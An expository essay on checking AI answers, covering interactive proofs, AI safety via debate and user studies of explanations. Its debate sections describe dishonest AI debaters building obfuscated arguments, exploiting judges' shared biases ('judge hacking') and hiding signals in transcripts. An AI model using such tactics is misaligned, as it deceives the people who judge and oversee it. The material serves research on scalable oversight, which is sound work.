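Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. A prover claims that a statement is true. A verifier asks questions, some chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. A good procedure has two properties. Completeness means that if the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules will very probably convince the verifier. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover, even one that breaks the rules, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier.

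These properties set limits on the two rates in the likelihood ratio. If a verifier accepts at least 90% of true claims and at most 1% of false ones, the ratio is at least 90. Being convinced is evidence only to the extent that the judge's procedure rejects false claims. A judge who believes everything has perfect completeness, but her ratio is 1, so her belief gives others no evidence that a claim is true.

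The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that shows how a weak check can become a strong one. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C, and that each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the multiplication the ordinary way would take a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier instead picks a random list of 1,000 zeros and ones. It multiplies B by the list and A by the result, then multiplies C by the same list and compares the two answers. This takes about three million multiplications.

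The answers always match if C is right and differ at least half the time if C is wrong. A wrong entry in C affects the comparison only when one particular digit in the random list is 1. Whatever the other digits are, switching that digit changes the discrepancy in the entry's row, so the discrepancy can be zero for at most one of the digit's two values.

One successful test therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 2. But the verifier can repeat the test with a new random list each time, and the chance that a wrong table passes ten tests is at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

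| Tests passed | Greatest chance that a wrong table passes them all | Probability that C is right, from a prior of 50% | From a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | over 99.99% | 99.99% |

The multiplication works only because the lists are independent and the prover can't predict them. A prover that knew the list in advance could make up a wrong table that passes. Using the same list ten times would be no better than using it once, and rereading an explanation is rather like that. If someone reads GPT-5.6 Sol's argument about the exploding shell without wondering whether the fragments land together, they probably won't wonder on the tenth reading either.

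*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory from a computer that carries out every check correctly to a person who questions a language model and sometimes slips. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have succeeded and rejects it as soon as one fails. More checking isn't always better if she is tired or careless, because each check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose she slips on 2% of her checks, and every slip favours the wrong verdict. If each check would otherwise catch a false claim half the time, a false claim passes ten checks only 0.12% of the time. But ten checks also lead her to reject 18% of true claims, and twenty would lead her to reject 33%.

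The theory works only if there is a limit on how often each check passes a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. Zhang and colleagues say that this limit has to come from the task. In one of their examples, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. If she picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and compares it with the room and speaker records, she has a known chance of finding a conflict. But if there are 200 requirements and only one conflict, that chance is 0.5%. Mathematicians can get a much stronger check from a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence in this theory, although they may help the person decide what to check next. For most of what people ask chatbots, nobody knows how often a wrong answer would pass their follow-up questions.

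### Proofs of knowledge

An interactive proof shows that a claim is true, but it may not show that the prover knows anything useful. Cryptographers care about this difference because, for example, a bank wants a customer to prove that she knows her secret key, and she wants to avoid revealing it. The work of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff suggested the idea of a "proof of knowledge", and in 1992 Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich gave what became a standard definition.

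A simplified version of a scheme by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how it works. The customer raises 2 to a secret power, divides the result by 23 and takes the remainder. If the secret is 7, 2⁷ is 128 and the remainder is 13. Everybody knows the 13, but only the customer should know the 7. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

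The customer, acting as prover, picks a random number, say 3, and keeps it to herself. She sends the bank the remainder of 2³, which is 8. The bank flips a coin. On heads, it asks for the random number and confirms that 2³ leaves 8. On tails, it asks for the sum of the random number and the secret, which is 10. (Sums of 11 or more start again from 0, because the remainders repeat after eleven steps.) The bank then confirms that 2¹⁰ and 8 × 13 leave the same remainder, 12. The sum doesn't reveal the secret, because the bank doesn't know the random number.

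An impostor can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, so she fails half the time. After ten rounds her chance of success is again 1 in 1,024. Suppose someone could save the prover's exact state just after she sends the 8, ask the heads question, restore the saved state and ask the tails question. The answers would be 3 and 10, and the difference between them is the secret. Cryptographers call a procedure that recovers a secret this way an extractor. Bellare and Goldreich define a protocol as a proof of knowledge if an extractor can recover the secret from any prover that succeeds more often than a set limit, which here is the impostor's success rate. The extractor may take longer when the prover's success rate is only slightly above that limit.

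The bank would learn nothing about the customer from a proof that 13 has a secret power of this kind, because that is true whoever she is. Similarly, a chatbot's answer can be correct even if the chatbot was guessing. The bank needs to establish that she could have answered either question, including the one it didn't ask. That ability is close to knowing in the demanding sense.

Ordinary explanations lack two things that make the scheme work. The first is an unpredictable question from the judge. A written record of one round might read "8, tails, 10". Someone who doesn't know the secret can produce the same record by starting with "tails" and 10 and working backwards to find that 8 fits. The record is good evidence for the bank, because it flipped the coin after seeing the 8, but it is no evidence for someone who reads it later. A model that writes a post-hoc explanation has the same freedom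 as someone faking the record, because it chooses both the steps to justify and the justifications.

Follow-up questions would help, and a language model is in one respect easier to question than a human witness, because a tester can save a conversation and ask many different questions from the same point, much as an extractor does. But for ordinary explanations, there is also no theorem showing that only a system that knows the answer could reply well. A model may have read good replies to the usual follow-up questions about centres of mass and still be unable to apply the principle to a shell that breaks in two.

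### Debate as a game

In an interactive proof, the verifier has to know which questions to ask. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving this job to a second AI system. Two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both systems on many such games, so that they learn to argue in whatever way wins.

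In one example, two systems advise a judge on where to go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first system replies that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so she changes her mind. The second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks, and she changes it back. She would have been wrong to stop as soon as she felt sure, because she felt sure twice before hearing about the express service. The game ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change her mind.

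The complete case for Bali would include every point and counterpoint about every destination, which is far too much to read. A debate follows a single line of argument through this material. If both sides always choose their best reply, whoever wins that line would also have won any other.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose one system claims that there are 169, and its opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. If the system's two figures add up to 169, at least one must be wrong, because the true figures are 95 below 500 and 73 above. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the two systems divide it again. After about ten rounds they disagree about only one number, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime. For the primes below a trillion, this would take about 40 rounds.

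In principle, the method covers a wide range of problems. A judge who can check one written argument can handle the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Irving and colleagues proved that a similar judge who watches a debate between perfect players can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They offer this as an analogy, since real systems are not perfect players and real judges make mistakes.

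For debates with human judges, "AI Safety via Debate" assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is plausible because a liar has to defend every point the opponent might attack, while the opponent has to find only one flaw. But according to the paper, whether the assumption holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Experiments since then have produced mixed results. The assumption clearly fails if the judge can't see the relevant facts. For example, two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

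Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose judging a debate's design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is. On this view, how well persuasiveness indicates truth depends on the debate's rules. Even in their very simple model, a debater that is about to lose has an incentive to confuse the judge or stall until time runs out.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

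In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano report on experiments in which people debated physics problems. Dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters used a word ambiguously and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. If the debaters were AI systems, researchers could save a copy of a debater whenever it made a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy wouldn't know what was said afterwards, so it couldn't adjust its meaning to fit.

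They could not stop one tactic, which they call an obfuscated argument. A debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check 20. If the honest debater could point to the flaw, one check would be enough. Otherwise, the judge can only pick steps at random, and she will miss the flaw 98% of the time. If correct arguments always pass, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so finding 20 good steps raises a 50% prior that the argument is correct to only 50.5%. She would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the mistake.

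The same 20 checks are much more informative if a false conclusion would require many mistakes:

| Wrong steps among 1,000 if the conclusion is false | Chance that 20 random checks find none | Probability that the conclusion is true, from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 55% |
| 100 | 12% | 89% |
| 200 | 1% | 99% |

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely on debate only for arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

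Such an argument is surprisingly easy to build. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a related statement A that could easily be true or false. It asserts A and also that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is false, it's the first, and if A is true, it's the second, because a true statement can't imply a false one. With slightly more careful wording, the debater can split each assertion in two again without adding any new errors. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, of which one is false, and even the debater doesn't know which.

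The judge can't reliably recognise obfuscated arguments by their length, because honest arguments can be just as long. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of their physics problems, one had about 30 parts with less than half of it expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single small point. A dishonest critic can also say that a sound argument probably has a mistake somewhere, just as an honest critic says of an obfuscated one.

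Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but to say which, the honest debater would need information about the factors that nobody knows how to obtain. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to distrust this trick, since factoring is well known to be hard. They think the physics arguments are more worrying because they don't look suspicious.

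One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the argument is of this kind. But an experienced physicist may distrust an approach only because similar ones have turned out messy before, and she can't easily prove that to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they couldn't write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. This is Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge again. A debate can therefore fail to reveal what a system knows even if the system is trying to be honest.

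### Making the prover find the mistake

One way to avoid obfuscation is to require a debater to write out its whole argument in a form people can check. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the side with the correct answer can then expect to do better even if its computing time is limited. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can check may be far too long to write, even when the system's own working is short.

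In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) keep the debate short and change what the opponent has to do. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true and does not have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses one claim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the two systems repeat the process on the claims that support the chosen one. The prover earns points for exposing errors or inconsistencies in the estimates, with more points for larger errors. In the last round, human judgement settles what is true.

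Suppose the 1,000 steps form a tree, in which ten main claims each rest on ten smaller claims, and each of those rests on ten steps. One step is wrong, and neither system can locate it. The estimator gives each main claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't identify the false one, so it probably picks a true one, and the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. The estimator then gives each smaller claim a 1% chance of being false in the next round, and each step a 0.1% chance in the round after that. The prover never finds a large error to expose. Yet the estimates are consistent with the whole argument being wrong, since one false main claim is enough to ruin it. The prover now loses if nobody can find the mistake.

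A dishonest estimator could use this tactic against an honest prover, defeating a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable. Suppose each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

If ten claims all have to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4 however many studies there are, because a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to remove the majority. They think people should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many uncertain claims.

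They also assume that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim that its argument might lead to. This is what they mean by an AI system knowing an answer, and it is again close to the demanding sense. Under both assumptions, an honest prover comes out ahead on average against any estimator. An honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's winnings low even if the argument is unstable, so the procedure errs towards rejecting true claims. This may be a problem for long mathematical proofs, because one wrong line can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending the steps of such proofs to a proof assistant instead.

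The computing power the estimator needs is "comparable" only if the prover splits each claim into a small, fixed number of parts. In the proven bound, each additional part multiplies the estimator's work by about eight, so two parts multiply it by 64, and the ten in the example above multiply it by about a billion. A better method might need much less.

More importantly for a judge, the theorem is about averages over many questions. It shows that training would reward a prover for answering correctly, provided the training finds the best strategies. It does not show that a judge should believe a prover she finds convincing in a single debate. She would also need to know that the system had been trained this way and that the training had worked.

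The paper's history shows why people check proofs more than once. The first version, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them among its six authors.

### Correct verdicts and mistaken judges

A procedure that reliably leads a judge to the right verdict may still leave her with other beliefs she has no good reason to hold. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe and the honest side wins, but from the many true facts available, it chose ones that hint at neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about maintenance, and the opponent had no reason to contest the hint, yet the judge may leave with a firm opinion about who is to blame.

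Holland and colleagues' mathematical model covers a narrower case. One debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent may challenge any report that is too far from the truth. Honest estimates vary a little, so the rules must allow some margin. A debater can use this margin to signal the answer to a different yes-or-no question by shifting every report slightly up for yes or slightly down for no. Holland and colleagues prove that small shifts hardly affect the debater's chance of winning, while the information they carry grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds until the transcript reveals the answer.

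As a remedy, they also propose letting the opponent challenge a lean that persists over many rounds. Looking at 100 rounds together reveals a lean about a tenth as large as the smallest one visible in a single round, but it gives the judge more to check. The theorem measures only how much a transcript reveals about the other question. It doesn't show that the judge will come to believe something false, as she would if the bridge's maintenance had been good. Still, a debate tests the claim that the two sides dispute, and a reader shouldn't be as confident in whatever else the winning side implied.

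The theorems about debate also assume that the final judgement, about one small point, is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on this method. It says that random mistakes in judgement should cancel out over thousands of training debates, but that systematic mistakes, such as those that come from human biases or emotions, don't, and a debater can learn to exploit them.

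A judge's average error rate can therefore be very misleading. Suppose a judge accepts 1% of the false statements she hears. If her mistakes are random, a debater whose case rests on one false statement succeeds 1% of the time. But suppose instead that she always accepts the same ten out of 1,000 false statements and rejects the rest. Her average error rate is still 1%, but a debater that has learned to rest its case on one of those ten will always succeed. Training two systems to win against the same judge rewards them for finding those ten.

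Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata discussed this danger in 2026 under the name "judge hacking". According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they ask how to design a jury to reduce it, and they warn about biases that jurors share. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three are wrong about the same statements, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and a debater that can identify those statements can win every time, however many such judges are on the jury.

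## Experiments in which people see one explanation

Most people who use a chatbot read one answer and one explanation, and then decide what to believe. They don't have a second system to look for mistakes, as in a debate, or a judge who knows what to ask, as in an interactive proof. Researchers have recreated this situation by showing people answers already known to be right or wrong and recording how often they accept each kind. The likelihood ratio is the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones.

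### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to each read 40 answers with explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. They were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about.

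The participants never saw the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured this confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". They compared how well the model's confidence and the participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in each model's usual style.

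| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of the readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

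Knowing something about the subject did not seem to help much. Among people who read GPT-3.5's explanations, the AUC was 0.60 for those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly and 0.58 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, but the model was right on 39% of those questions, so on average they would have done better to keep its answer.

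### Longer explanations and more cautious ones

In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. The shortest versions stated the answer and the degree of certainty in about nine words and gave no reasons. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words long, depending on the model.

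Readers trusted the answer more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for the versions without reasons. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's real confidence, so "I am sure" often came before a guess.

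To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the responses from the second experiment. They kept only those in which the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" for an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated than in the first experiment and separated right answers from wrong ones better, though it still fell short of the model's own.

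The improvement came from the statement of certainty, which expressed the model's probability in words. A plain percentage might have worked as well. The readers' own answers did not become more accurate, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one.

Current models would answer most of these questions correctly, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to notice than those of GPT-3.5.

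### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues compared the kinds of text that a user of a newer model might see. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The researchers chose high-school graduates because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

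The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc argument for the answer, or post-hoc arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 | 53.8% |
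| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 | 60.4% |

All the ratios are low. If a judge starts out 50% confident that an answer is correct, accepting a bare answer should raise that confidence to 53%, and accepting one that came with arguments on both sides should raise it to 59%. Converted to AUCs, the results for the four kinds of explanation lie between about 0.57 and 0.61. Readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues scored almost the same with different models and much easier questions.

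In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace judged answers as well overall as people who saw arguments on both sides. Compared with the bare answer, the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, as an informative explanation should. Arguments on both sides raised acceptance of correct answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides really help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

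People accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones with arguments on both sides, summaries or traces than with the answer alone, although the paper also states that only arguments on both sides had both effects. Traces increased the rejection of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. The one-sided argument was the only kind of explanation that made people accept more wrong answers, and it increased acceptance of those by 4 points, compared with 14 for correct answers.

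The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, has a similar problem. The paper reports that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust, but it was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. In the other groups it was between 40.9% and 43.9%. A footnote attributes the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so limited knowledge should have affected every group.

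Arguments on both sides have an advantage where accepting a wrong answer is dangerous. People who saw these arguments accepted about 47 out of 100 wrong answers, while people who saw the trace accepted 54. But those who saw the arguments also rejected more correct answers, 32 out of 100 instead of 25. Rejecting correct answers matters more as models improve. If an AI system were right 90% of the time and people accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with traces and 66% with arguments on both sides, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

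The study is too small to settle which kind of explanation is best. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements by 25 people, so it could easily be off by 10 points. The trace widened the gap between the two acceptance rates by about 15 points compared with the bare answer. A rough 95% confidence interval for that improvement runs from −4 to +34 points, and accounting for each person making several judgements would widen it. Some of the rates also differ by a point or so between two of the paper's tables. Explanations probably helped a little, but the differences between the kinds of explanation may be noise.

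Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they could not judged correctly 46.7% of the time when they saw only the answer, 51.2% with a one-sided argument and 58.9% with the trace. The people who most needed help therefore did little better than chance with the kind of explanation that participants most often said helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

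People's reactions to the traces support the same conclusion. When participants said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were right. Most of the answers with traces that seemed unhelpful were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a fairly good warning.

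Based on the acceptance rates, if an answer has a 50% chance of being correct beforehand, that chance is 58% once a judge has read the trace and accepted the answer, and 35% if the judge has rejected it. When judges read a summary instead, a rejected answer still has a 41% chance of being correct. If this difference is real, the summaries that commercial chatbots show may hide some of the confusion that would have made readers more cautious.

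### More reliance without more accuracy

If explanations carry so little information, making them more persuasive should not help people decide better. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Some used facts such as study time and absences to predict whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Others predicted whether a person in old US census data earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o also predicted each case, and was right about two thirds of the time for students and about three quarters of the time for incomes.

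For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. But accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the AI's prediction, though extremely persuasive explanations did not raise the rate further. Their exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off.

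GPT-4o was usually right, so following it more often should have raised accuracy somewhat. To find out why it didn't, Marusich and colleagues ran an analysis they had not planned in advance. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong ones, which cancelled the benefit. In each group, between 22% and 31% of people were more accurate than the AI. The shares were lowest in the two groups that saw persuasive explanations, though this difference could be chance.

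### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a simple theory of results like these. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Their measure of success is whether a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone, a demanding standard that researchers call complementary performance.

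The main example is a maze. An AI system says that there is a way through, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the user can only trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the user can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. As with the problems in NP, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The drawn path can confirm the system's answer but can't refute it, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't rule out another way through.

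A small change to the task can make the same explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to one exit does not show that it is the nearest. The shortest paths to all three would make the comparison easy.

The form of an explanation therefore matters less than whether the reader can use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that both highlight part of a text. If the question is where Einstein was born, the reader can verify the answer from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm. If the question is whether a film review is favourable, highlighted praise for the special effects is not enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

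Even a poor AI system can be useful if people can verify its answers. In another of their examples, a system identifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let people recognise with certainty when it is right. A person who gets 80% right alone can accept those answers and work out the rest herself, raising her accuracy to 82%. Someone who gets 50% right alone would reach 55%.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that in 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five cases where the explanation did allow verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld already knew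 the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

Their theory fits Marusich and colleagues' experiment well. A student's absences and study time do not determine whether the student passes, so no explanation based on them could let a reader verify the prediction. In two other experiments, people had something they could check.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants saw an answer from a fictional chatbot, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. ChatGPT had written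 each explanation to defend the answer shown. The last column of the table combines right and wrong answers in equal numbers.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 | 52.6% |
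| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 | 51.5% |

Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, so the likelihood ratio was below 1. This is mostly due to the choice of questions, since people already found the wrong answers plausible. But it shows that being convinced can be evidence against an answer when the judge shares a common misconception.

Explanations increased agreement with the chatbot's answers whether they were right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. With sources but no explanations, participants were right slightly more often than either the chatbot, which was right half the time, or the pilot group, a small case of complementary performance. People seem to have learned nothing from the explanations about which answers were right. Without sources, participants rated how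 well the explanation justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a wrong answer, participants wrote a follow-up question 65% of the time when they saw neither an explanation nor sources, but only 28% of the time when they saw an explanation. This is what Nguyen would expect if a feeling of clarity leads people to stop investigating. Explanations reduced follow-up questions just as readily when they defended a false answer.

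The sources could help only people who read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who did not. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Most of the time, people who had opened a source still agreed with the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues had checked that the links were real and relevant, which chatbot users cannot take for granted.

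A reader can sometimes detect a mistake without any outside source. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 70% of the time when it contradicted itself. Part of this difference may be due to the particular questions, since only three had contradictory explanations. The 70% agreement rate still suggests that people often don't check an explanation for contradictions, even when doing so would reveal the mistake.

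### Evidence on the same screen

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence next to the AI's answer, so readers didn't have to follow a link to another page. They asked 208 people to imagine that they were publishing fact-checks with the help of an AI system. Participants saw eight claims, each with the AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that they could open with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

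One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. One of the documents showed that the claim came from a distorted quotation. According to the original, a badly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so within three years.

People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise a prior of 50% to 67%. The ratio is clearly higher than for any explanation in Palod and colleagues' study. Only three participants opened none of the evidence documents, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

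The researchers also divided participants into three groups. One read an explanation of the verdict, one read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and one saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they used the AI's verdicts, whether those were right or wrong. But 83% of the people who saw only the restatement opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations partly replaced the evidence, but did not measurably improve or harm people's decisions.

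People used 63% of the AI's high-certainty verdicts and 47% of its low-certainty ones, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was equally likely to be right at either level of certainty. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped readers only because that confidence was a fair guide to whether the model was right.

Warren and colleagues credit the evidence with helping people judge the AI. This is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had access to the evidence, so the results can't show how much it helped. The correct and wrong verdicts also concerned different claims, and there were only eight claims in all. Some of the wrong verdicts may have looked implausible from the start. Choosing to do more research is also a milder response than rejecting an answer. A likelihood ratio from this experiment is therefore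 only loosely comparable with one from an exam problem.

### How well the theory fits

Fok and Weld's theory accounts for most of these results. Explanations helped accuracy least when readers could not check them, as with the students' grades. People did better when they had sources or documents, and explanations that visibly contradicted themselves persuaded fewer people.

Palod and colleagues' results are harder to fit to the theory. The benefit was small, although the theory might predict a large one because a competent reader can check a physics derivation line by line. Presumably, most participants were not competent enough to do this. Yet participants who said they could not solve the problem still seemed to learn something from the trace. They may have noticed that a trace was hesitant or muddled without being able to check any of its steps. If so, an explanation can give readers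 useful evidence about an answer without letting them verify it, much as Goldman's novice can learn something from how an expert argues.

Fok and Weld say that verification is a matter of degree and depends on the reader, and give the example of a maze with 90% of the path drawn. This flexibility makes their theory harder to test, because whether or not an explanation helps, the result can be explained afterward by how easy it made the answer to verify. A fair test would first measure how long one group of people takes to check each explanation and how often they check it correctly, and then have another group use the same explanations to decide.

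The theory also implies that whether an explanation is faithful matters little for a single decision. A path drawn through a maze proves that there is a way out, even if the system found the answer by some other method. How the system found the answer matters more to someone deciding whether to trust it on the next maze.

Fok and Weld also warn against judging people only by whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. The person should accept the system's answer even when it turns out to be wrong, because she had no way of knowing. In the experiments by Kim, Palod and Warren and their colleagues, the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than current chatbots are about ordinary questions. Some participants may have accepted wrong answers because accepting a chatbot's answer usually works for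 them outside the laboratory.

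## Experiments on whether truth makes an AI more persuasive

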